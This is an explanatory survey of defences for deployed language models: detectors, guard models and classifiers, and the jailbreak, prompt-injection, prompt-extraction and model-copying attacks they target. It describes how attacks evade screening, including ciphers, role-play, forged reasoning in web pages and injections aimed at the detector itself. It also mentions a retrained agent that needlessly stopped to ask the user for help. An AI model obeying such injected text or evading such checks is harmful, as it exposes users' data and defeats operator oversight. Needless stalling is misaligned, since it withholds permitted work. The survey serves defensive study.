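# Prompt Detection and Secure Serving as Defences for Deployed Language Models

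## What attackers want from a deployed language model, and where defences sit

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and then deploy them, which means running them on servers and letting the public query them through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), on which other firms build products. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the safeguards the company places around it.

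Companies defend a deployed model in two broad ways. They screen text with a detector, a separate program or model that scores how likely a prompt or reply is to be malicious and blocks it if the score is too high. They also restrict what the model, its tools and its serving machines can expose, so that an attacker who gets past the screening gains little. Specialists disagree about how far to trust each approach, partly because they have different attackers in mind.

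### One request, from login to reply

In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, the software developer Willison (2025) gives the example of an email assistant. Its user asks it to find the latest message with their travel itinerary, pull out the flight number and forward it to their partner. A request like this typically passes through eight stages.

A request first goes through an account check, where the service verifies the user by a login or an API key. An attacker can steal a key, or open new accounts as fast as the company closes old ones. The request then reaches the gateway, the server that receives traffic, counts each account's queries and controls which settings a customer may change. Some of those settings help attackers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a provider can weaken some attacks by withholding the probabilities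 behind the model's word choices, and can make others harder by capping the number of queries.

An input detector then scores the message. Attackers try to get past it by rewording or encoding their requests. NIST notes that if the detector is also a language model, it may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

If the message passes, the service assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process for this request. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions about what the application is for and how to use its tools. The conversation so far, the user's message and any retrieved documents follow. Some attackers want to read the system prompt, which developers often regard as a trade secret. NIST cites research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Other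 attackers plant text in a document that the service will later retrieve.

The model turns the context into output. A user may try to draw out an answer that the developer wants withheld, and an intruder who reaches the machine may try to copy the model's weights. An output detector checks the draft answer before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, though an attacker may try to evade it by asking for the answer in a disguised form.

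The model needs tools to fulfil the itinerary request. A tool is a function, such as searching the mailbox, sending a message, fetching a web page or running code, that the model invokes by writing a formatted call. Ordinary software, called the tool executor, carries out the call. A language model that acts through tools is an agent, and it works in a loop. The executor runs the search, the result is added to the context, and the model uses it to write the next call. Each turn of the loop can therefore bring in text that the user never wrote, which a detector that screens only the user's messages will miss. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) noted in *Not what you've signed up for* that some systems at the time did not filter text arriving by this route. The tool executor can also turn a harmful output into a harmful action, such as forwarding a file or running a database command that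 no person has checked.

The last step is showing the reply on the user's screen, which can also leak private data. If the page loads images automatically, it will request any image address the model writes, and that address can carry private data to the server's owner. The provider can still look for attacks in its logs afterwards. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to watch the logs for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack.

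### Four things an attacker may want

Attackers' most familiar aim is to get prohibited help from the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer means to prevent, such as instructions for making a drug. The attacker is the user, who needs only an ordinary account, and any harm falls on other people. NIST sorts the hand-written techniques into two groups. In one, the attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, often through role-play. In the other, the attacker puts the request into a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a rare language or a cipher. Attackers also automate the search for jailbreaks, using optimisation or a second model that proposes prompts while a third judges the results. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited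 behaviours. It worries developers much more than a narrow one because whoever finds it can reuse it for other questions.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, as when someone orders a translation service to stop translating and print its system prompt. In indirect injection, the text arrives in a web page, email, file or tool result, and the victim is usually the user. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, but does have what NIST calls "resource control", the power to change something the model will read.

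Greshake and colleagues listed many ways to deliver injected text, including websites pushed up the search rankings, emails, code libraries, and words on a page that human readers can't see. What the attacker gains depends on the application. A hijacked search assistant might give a slanted summary. A hijacked email assistant might forward private messages, or send the injected text to everyone in the address book, as a computer worm does.

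Jailbreaks and injections overlap, since developers write some safety rules into the system prompt and an injection can override them. Willison still insists on keeping the terms apart, for a reason that matters for detectors. A detector trained on jailbreaks but sold as protection against injection may stop a sentimental story designed to elicit a napalm recipe, yet let through a plain request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to some address. The second request's wording is harmless, and the request would be legitimate if the user had made it. It is an attack only because it came from a stranger's email. To catch it, a detector must consider where the text came from and what the user asked for.

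Other attackers want the model itself. If they steal the weights, they have the whole model and can retrain it to remove its refusals. They would steal the weights by breaking into servers or recruiting insiders, and may never send a prompt for a detector to score.

Attackers can also copy a model through its answers, without breaking in. NIST cites a proof that reconstructing even a functionally equivalent model from queries is computationally prohibitive in general, so attackers instead collect many answers and train an approximate copy on them. Queries can also reveal some of a model's internals. Carlini and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, used queries alone to recover the width of commercial models' internal layers and, up to certain symmetries, one complete layer of weights. In August 2026, *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026) described researchers who had recovered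 the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through the companies' own interfaces. Such reasoning would be useful for training a copy, though the attack stopped working after the researchers reported it. An attacker's individual queries can look like anyone else's, so the evidence of copying lies mostly in their volume and pattern.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

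Injection is a serious problem because models can't reliably keep track of who wrote what. Before a model processes a context, software splits the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text, such as a stranger's email, into tokens (words or fragments of words) and joins them into one sequence. Developers put markers around each part to show its role, and train the model to give the system prompt more authority than the user and to treat tool output as information only. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and only training makes the model follow them. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

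Prompt injection became publicly known in 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the start-up reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, received confirmation within 30 minutes, and published its report on 22 September. Riley Goodside had already posted examples on 11 September in which GPT-3, when told to translate a sentence, followed a command inside the sentence instead. The next day, Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) gave the problem its name, and within days Twitter users were hijacking a recruitment start-up's bot that replied to any mention of remote work. People immediately proposed using a second model as a detector, and Marco Buono responded with an injection that also told the detector to report nothing. That November, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt*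 (2022) distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker replaces the model's task, from prompt leaking, where the attacker extracts the developer's instructions. In all these cases the attacker typed the text in. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection in February 2023, with demonstrations against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input, such as a username, into a command written in the database language SQL, a malicious visitor can enter a command of their own. Programmers reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately so that the database never executes the input. In 2022 Willison hoped for prompts that worked the same way, but by April 2023 he had added a note that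 this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries enforce a distinction that database engines already make between commands and data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on their behalf.

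In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models confuse roles internally. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers (system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its reply). They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify which marker enclosed a given token. Because the passages were identical under every marker, the probe could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers, which should have marked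 every word as the user's. In this model, the style of the reasoning text affected how it was represented internally more than the markers around it did.

Attackers can exploit that. In one test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page, and an attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Fake user commands hidden in the page succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most of the models, and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. When the page also contained a forged passage of reasoning that justified the command, the success rate rose to 56–70%. Much of the effect came from the style of the forgeries. In a related test, rewording them to make the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data using more ordinary injections, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least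 confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

The low figures in that first test show that training does teach models to resist familiar kinds of injection. Ye and colleagues think the models have memorised what attacks look like and do not track where text came from, which would explain why an unfamiliar forgery did so well. All six models they attacked with forged reasoning came from OpenAI, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the percentages may not carry over to other makers' models or to current systems, though the rewording result is harder to dismiss.

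Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) observes that fine-tuning a standard architecture does not enforce this separation. It therefore applies a fixed rotation to the numerical representation of every data token before the model processes it, so that the same word is represented differently depending on whether it is an instruction or data. The experiments used plain pretrained models and a public set of instruction-following examples, which are very different from the conditions a commercial agent faces. It is too early to rule out an architectural solution. For the models that companies now deploy, David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed.

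### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector gives each text a score, and the service blocks texts that score above a threshold chosen by its operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Someone judging how likely an alarm is to be real needs a third measure, precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.

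A detector's precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose two detectors, each with 95% recall, screen the same 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | under 9% | about 66% |

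A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, yet it buries the 950 real alarms under 9,990 false ones. Staff who reviewed the alarms by hand would read more than eleven for each attack they found. In symbols, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When attacks are rare, *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is close to one, so *f* must also be tiny for most alarms to be real. Here it must be below about 0.095%. If only 100 of the million requests were malicious, even the better detector's precision would drop to about 16%.

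Recall is 95% in both columns of the table, but the right-hand column describes a better detector. An operator usually cannot match it by raising the threshold on the left-hand detector, because a higher threshold cuts false alarms but also lets more attacks through. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Recall also depends on who is attacking. Testers often measure it with static attacks, taken from a fixed list compiled before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees what the defence blocks and revises the attack in response. A detector that does well on static attacks can still do badly against adaptive ones. The false-positive rate is steadier because harmless users are not trying to trigger the detector, though it still varies with the kind of text they send.

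People who work on these defences prioritise different ones. Those who favour screening argue that a good detector stops most attacks before they do any harm, and that users will tolerate the false alarms. David C and Willison expect some attacks to get past any detector, and want ordinary code to limit what the model can then do. Others put securing the machines and the weights first, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the filters. Still others would control who may query the model and how much it returns, since someone who copies a model through its answers may never send a prompt that looks malicious.

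## The case for screening prompts with a separate detector

People who favour detectors mostly accept that a model can't reliably tell instructions from data, but they argue that companies need a defence they can install now. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) presents Meta's open-source screening system for agents as "a final layer of defense", needed because no deterministic solution exists. Meta runs the system in production.

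A separate detector leaves the main model unchanged, which suits the many firms that rent a model through an API and cannot retrain it. Firms that train their own models may also hesitate to retrain them, because teaching a model to resist injections can make it worse at its job. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to carry out an authorised password change. The original model fetched the verification code and finished the task, but the retrained model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish without help. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, an earlier training method lowered the task completion rate of Google's open model Gemma by seven percentage points. The method introduced in *RAISED* weakens this argument for detectors, because it cut the share of attacked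 runs in which the attacker succeeded from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered task completion by only one point.

Detectors are also cheap. *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a product page from the hosting company Groq, lists Meta's small detector at $0.04 per million tokens, or about $20 for a million passages of 512 tokens. Operators can respond quickly to a newly discovered attack by adding a rule or installing a new detector, without changing the main model. A detector also leaves a log. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's model card for the same detector, recommends using it to find bad actors and patterns of misuse as well as to block attacks.

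Firms that don't want to run their own detector can use a hosted one. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks user prompts and attached documents for attacks, and Google's Model Armor screens both prompts and responses. OpenAI's moderation service also checks inputs and outputs, but it looks for harmful content, and a prompt injection may not contain any.

### Rules, decoding and stored attacks

The simplest detector is a list of patterns. For example, a regular expression can match the word "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". LlamaFirewall accepts custom rules of this kind, and Chennabasappa and colleagues stress that any developer who can write a regular expression or a prompt can update an agent's defences. Rules run almost instantly, and the log shows which pattern matched. However, an attacker can get past these rules by rewording or disguising the request.

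Some trained detectors also miss disguised attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on jailbreaks written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Meta's Prompt Guard and OpenAI's moderation service caught none, while Llama Guard 4, a much larger language model, caught all of them. An operator can help the weaker detectors by running a small program that finds strings resembling a known encoding, decodes them, and sends the detector both the original and the decoded text. The program can also strip out invisible characters.

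Another cheap check looks for text that no person would write. Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, list perplexity filtering among the existing methods. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p* over all the tokens),

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token in view of those before it. Automated searches for jailbreaks often produce strings of gibberish, which have very high perplexity. An injection in ordinary English does not, and passes.

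A store of past attacks is more flexible than a list of patterns because software can compare texts by meaning. Chang and colleagues' system scores each new prompt by its similarity to the three closest jailbreaks in the store. If that finds nothing, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers. The system checks the main model's response in a similar way, and if this catches an attack that the input check missed, it adds the prompt to the store. In a trial that started without the usual collection of attacks, the detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 malicious prompts, with no retraining. The system can't learn this way from an attack that both checks miss.

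### Small encoders trained on known attacks

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole passage at once and produces numbers describing it, instead of writing a reply as a chatbot would. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector are both encoders from Microsoft's DeBERTa family, trained further to recognise attacks. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on ordinary web text, harmless user prompts, public collections of injections and jailbreaks, synthetic injections, and attacks that had worked against earlier versions. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the security company combined 22 public datasets with injections based on research papers, security competitions and suggestions from users.

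To score a passage, the software splits it into tokens and the encoder turns these into a single list of numbers. A final layer converts the list into two values, *b* for harmless and *m* for malicious. The score is then

score = exp(*m*) / (exp(*m*) + exp(*b*)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the developer documentation, a greeting scores 0.001 and a command to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.

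How a developer trains an encoder can matter more than its size. Ordinary training rewards the encoder for choosing the right label. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta also penalised extreme confidence on harmless training examples, to keep the encoder from fitting them too closely and then misclassifying unfamiliar text. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless English prompts, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of the attacks in Meta's private test, while Prompt Guard 2, with the same number of parameters, caught 97.5%. Meta credits most of the gain to the penalty. A version of Prompt Guard 2 about a quarter of the size caught 88.7% and took 19.3 milliseconds per passage on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, compared with 92.4 for the larger version.

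Encoders can process only short inputs. Prompt Guard 2, for example, reads at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so Meta advises splitting longer documents into segments and scanning them in parallel. Overlapping the segments makes it less likely that a split will cut an attack in half, but each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of triggering the detector, a document of 20 segments would trigger it about 18% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because segments of one document tend to resemble each other, but an operator who screens long documents still needs a stricter threshold for flagging a segment than one based on single-passage tests.

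Meta has also narrowed what the detector looks for. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident. Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful", and the second version flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. This avoids many false alarms, but the detector can miss the kind of injection Willison worried about, a politely worded request to forward the sales figures. Protect AI's detector covers only English, does not detect jailbreaks, and raises false alarms on system prompts.

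### Screening an email before the agent reads it

Suppose the email assistant from the previous section searches for its user's travel itinerary and finds a 1,200-token message. If the developer has installed an encoder with a threshold of 0.90, screening works as follows.

1. The tool executor runs the search and passes the result to the screening software before the model sees it.
2. The software decodes any disguised text and divides the message into three overlapping segments.
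3. The encoder scores the segments at 0.01, 0.98 and 0.02.
4. The software takes the highest score, finds that it exceeds the threshold, and records the message, the score and the time in a log.
5. It replaces the message with a short notice that the content was withheld as a possible injection.
6. The model reads the notice and decides what to do next, such as telling the user or trying another message.

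If the second segment contained a command to forward the user's private mail, the model never reads it, however susceptible it might have been.

The detector may also flag a harmless message. An airline might have written, "Please disregard our previous message and use the new flight number below." Those words resemble an attack, so the user's agent sees a notice in place of the email and never gets the new flight number. The agent might tell the user that it could not read the message. It might instead find the airline's earlier email and forward the old flight number, which is worse because nobody would notice the mistake. Withholding only the flagged segment would preserve the rest of the email, but the new flight number is in that segment. Dhouib and colleagues point out that tool results often contain instructions that an agent has to follow, such as a request to enter a code sent by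 email.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such errors on AgentDojo, using a DeBERTa encoder trained to detect injections and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With no attacks under way, the encoder raised false alarms in 61.86% of tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 80% to 38%. Each flag ended the whole run, which is harsher than replacing one message. A better-calibrated detector also disrupts fewer tasks. Meta tuned several detectors on AgentDojo so that each reduced task completion by 3%, and at that setting Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks while Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2%. Meta makes Prompt Guard 2 and ran the comparison, so the result deserves some caution.

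### Language models as guards

A larger language model can judge a request by following a written explanation of what to look for. In December 2023, Meta released the first of its Llama Guard models, a version of the chatbot Llama 2 7B retrained to spot toxic content in a model's inputs or outputs. It reads the text and writes "safe" or "unsafe". Willison described it at the time as an open alternative to OpenAI's moderation service, and noted that Meta's release offered little against prompt injection. Llama Guard 4, which Meta announced alongside LlamaFirewall, also handles images.

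Newer guards reason before they classify a text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model, takes a policy written by the operator along with the text to classify, and works through how the policy applies. An operator that wants to forbid something new can edit the policy without collecting examples and retraining the model.

A one-word verdict gives the operator no threshold to adjust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, get a finer score by asking the guard to grade a prompt's maliciousness from 0 to 9. They ignore the digit it would write and look at the probabilities it assigns to all ten. If it gives 60% to the digit 8 and 40% to the digit 6, the grade is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2. They then ask the guard how harmless the same prompt is, and combine the two grades:

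score = ½ × maliciousness + ½ × (9 − harmlessness).

With a harmlessness grade of 2.4, the final score is 6.9. Asking both questions offsets some of the bias from each one's wording. The researchers also put graded examples in the prompt so that the guard grades according to the operator's policy.

Results depend heavily on which model is used as the detector. Wu and Maslowski gave three small open models the same instructions for detecting injections. Google's Gemma 3 caught 96% of a sample of injected emails, but let through only 58% of a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini let through 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 17% of the emails. Changing the detector's model can therefore shift the balance between missed attacks and false alarms as much as a large change of threshold would. Language models are also slow. Each verdict could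 take several seconds on a local machine, whereas Wu and Maslowski cite about 0.02 seconds for Sentinel, a commercial encoder.

In return, a language model can compare an agent's behaviour with the user's request. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes AlignmentCheck, a guard that does this by checking an agent's reasoning for departures from the user's goal. It could in principle catch the polite request for the sales figures. Chennabasappa and colleagues call it experimental, but report that in general scenarios it prevents indirect injections better than earlier approaches.

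### Tests that bring an injection into the open

Some detectors test whether an injection works instead of checking what it looks like. In a known-answer test, the defender gives a spare model a simple task, such as repeating a random string, followed by the suspect text. The model repeats the string if the text contains no instructions, but it may obey an injection instead, in which case the missing string reveals the attack.

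Ordinary models are unreliable at this, since a fairly robust one will ignore the injection and repeat the string. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the spare model to be easier to hijack. Write *L*(*x*) for how far the model is from repeating the secret string after reading the text *x*. The defender wants *L* to be low for clean text and high for attacked text, so training adjusts the model to minimise

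*β* × (average *L* over clean text) − (average *L* over attacked text),

where *β* sets how much false alarms matter. A simulated attacker works against this. It searches for injections that keep *L* low and still make the application's main model do what the attacker wants. Training alternates between the two, so that each round's detector learns from attacks designed to fool the previous one.

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights of both models and the wording of the test, but not the secret string. An attacker who knew the string could include it in the injection. The method has trouble when the attacker's task is the same as the application's. For example, a spammer can get past a spam filter by wording a message so that the filter calls it harmless, without adding a new instruction. Nothing in the message then diverts the spare model from repeating its string.

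MELON, a detector by Zhu and colleagues, checks whether an agent has been hijacked by running it twice. It is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's actions depend mostly on the injected text and little on the user's request. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, MELON pauses the call and runs the model again on the same tool results, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the user asked for a flight number and both runs try to email the same stranger, the command almost certainly came from the tool results, so MELON stops the agent before the email goes out.

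The software turns each call into a short description and then into a list of numbers, and raises an alarm when two lists have a similarity above 0.8. For emails it compares only the recipients, because the two runs may word the message differently. It also stores every call from the second run, since the real agent may finish part of the user's task before turning to the attacker's. An injection that the agent ignores does not set off the alarm, so the user's task can continue, whereas an encoder that screened the same text would have blocked it.

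MELON has no secret string. It assumes that the attacker can plant text in the outside world but can't see the model's inputs and outputs. Its test also depends on the injected command working without the user's request. It roughly doubles the cost of calls to the model, though the two runs can happen at the same time. MELON checks only tool calls, which explains most of its failures. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

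Zhu and colleagues also show mathematically that if the defender makes *n* second runs with different neutral requests and averages the similarities, the chance of error falls exponentially with *n*. With average similarities of 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for hijacked ones, and a threshold of 0.5, the bound on that chance for 100 runs is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. The formula requires the runs' errors to be independent, which is doubtful when every run uses the same model on the same injected text. Few operators would also pay for 100 extra runs at each step.

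### Guards for agents that browse the web

An attacker can hide an injection from a text-only detector by placing it in an image, or from a detector that reads screenshots by placing it in code that the browser does not display. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a guard that reads the page's code, a screenshot and the user's request together. It outputs a short explanation, a verdict on whether the page is malicious, and the injection's location and purpose. The smaller of its two versions, with 0.8 billion parameters, is fast enough to return a verdict before the agent has chosen its next action, so it can run in parallel without slowing the agent down.

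The researchers trained the guard on about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation sites, including email, shopping and social media. They inserted attacks as pop-ups, banners, comments and messages, and put harmless text in the same places so that the guard would not learn to treat every pop-up as an attack. About half the examples were harmless.

Prompt injection can also work against a guard that reads instructions. To counter this, Cao and colleagues added 10,500 malicious examples containing text aimed at the guard, such as a request to ignore suspicious content, and the same number of harmless ones. In one test where such text appeared in both the code and the screenshot, the larger version detected 17% of attacks before this step and all of them afterwards. In the last stage of training, another model generated new attacks, kept a record of the ones that failed, and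 tried again. A separate checker discarded attacks that made no sense, and the guard was trained on the ones it had missed.

### Developers' figures side by side

The following results come from the developers' own tests.

| Detector | Developer | Test | Threshold | Result against attacks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Meta | Private set of English jailbreaks | Set to give 1% false positives | 97.5% caught | 1% of prompts |
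| DeBERTa v3, version 2 | Protect AI | 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training | Not given | 99.7% caught | About 9% of prompts (calculated) |
| DataSentinel | Liu and colleagues | Seven short language tasks, nine kinds of attack | None: the string is present or missing | At least 93% caught | Near 0% of texts |
| MELON | Zhu and colleagues | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | Similarity of 0.8 | Successful attacks cut from 16.1% to 0.2% of attacked runs | 9.3% of tasks |
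| WARD, 0.8B | Cao and colleagues | Unseen sites for attacks, WebArena for false alarms | None: the guard writes a verdict | 99.6% caught | 0.26% of steps |

Protect AI publishes its detector's accuracy, precision and recall but not its false-positive rate. The 9% false-positive rate is calculated from those three figures, which also imply that about half the test prompts were attacks. The published precision of 91.6% depends on that share. If only one prompt in a thousand were malicious, as in the previous section's example, about 1% of the prompts the detector flagged would be attacks.

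The rates in the last column aren't directly comparable, because WARD's is per step and MELON's is per task. WARD's 0.26% is about 20 false alarms over 7,605 agent steps on WebArena, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, and task completion fell by only 0.37%. MELON's 9.3% is nine of 97 tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms were justified because nobody had checked the instructions. They have a point about the risk, but a user who wants help with a to-do list would still consider the result a failure.

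Detectors can also do much worse on another developer's test. On Cao and colleagues' unseen web pages, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but caught only 9.4% of attacks, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 41%. DataSentinel caught 43%, and only 59% of its alarms were correct in a test where half the pages were malicious. None of the three was designed for web pages, and Prompt Guard 2 targets only explicit attempts to override instructions, which attackers can easily avoid when they plant a comment or product description.

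## The case for classifiers that read the whole conversation and the model's internal state

Prompt Guard 2 and similar detectors judge a passage of text from outside the model they protect. A company that runs its own model can score an answer together with the question while the model is still writing. It can also read the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. These reflect the whole conversation so far, and the model computes them anyway. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind argue that classifiers using this information can match or beat a separate screening model with a small fraction of the compute.

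The companies have mostly applied the idea to a few dangerous subjects. Anthropic's best-known classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Google's look for requests to carry out cyberattacks. This narrow scope is one reason their results look better than those of small detectors, which have to recognise attacks on any subject. It also means these classifiers would not flag an injected email telling an agent to forward the sales figures.

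### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic published the first version of its classifiers in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The researchers found the allowed list essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

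They then had language models write the training data. A model that had not been trained to refuse produced questions in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the form of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless questions collected from contractors. The company can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new data, without waiting to collect real attacks.

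The researchers used this data to retrain two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and updates its score after every token, so the service can stop an answer partway through.

Training the output classifier is awkward because each label covers a whole answer, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Suppose an answer has *T* tokens, *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *p*ₖ is the classifier's estimate, after *k* tokens, of the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. Training minimises

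loss = *λ* × (next-token loss) + the sum of BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ) for *k* = 1 to *T*.

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log *p*ₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₖ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The next-token loss measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text. Including it discourages the classifier from fitting the training labels too closely, and *λ* sets its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replace *p*ₖ with the highest estimate up to position *k*. This matches the service, which cannot undo a decision to stop. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the output classifier stopped 117 only after they had already shown enough text to be harmful.

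### What the first version blocked and what it cost

Anthropic tested two quite different systems, and only one was practical. The other, a prototype, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

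The improved system used smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test of it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. They succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was protected only by its refusal training, and 4.4% of the time once the classifiers were added. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model with no refusal training, so the 86% does not describe jailbreak attempts in general. The prompts also came from a fixed list, although some were designed to get past classifiers and some used techniques absent from the training data.

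The improved system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This is about 19 more refused conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference. The system also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on the models' prices and an average conversation of about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from reading long prompts a second time.

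In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. By its figures, the 339 people who got the model to answer at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out some other way.

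### Judging an answer together with its question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that ciphers and substituted words worked because the output classifier never read the question. If a user tells the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", the answer looks like a recipe to anyone who hasn't read that instruction. Raising the classifier's sensitivity doesn't help much, because the evidence is in text it doesn't receive. Other attackers scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking prompt and had the model reassemble them. The input classifier missed the fragments, and a disguised answer could then get past the output classifier.

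These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two is worrying because it suggests attackers could find tricks that lower the model's performance less.

The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates a response together with the conversation that led to it. It scores the prompt before the model begins to answer, then scores new tokens in batches together with the prompt as the answer grows. It reuses stored computations instead of reprocessing the whole conversation each time. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than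 the old pair because a larger classifier now processed the outputs.

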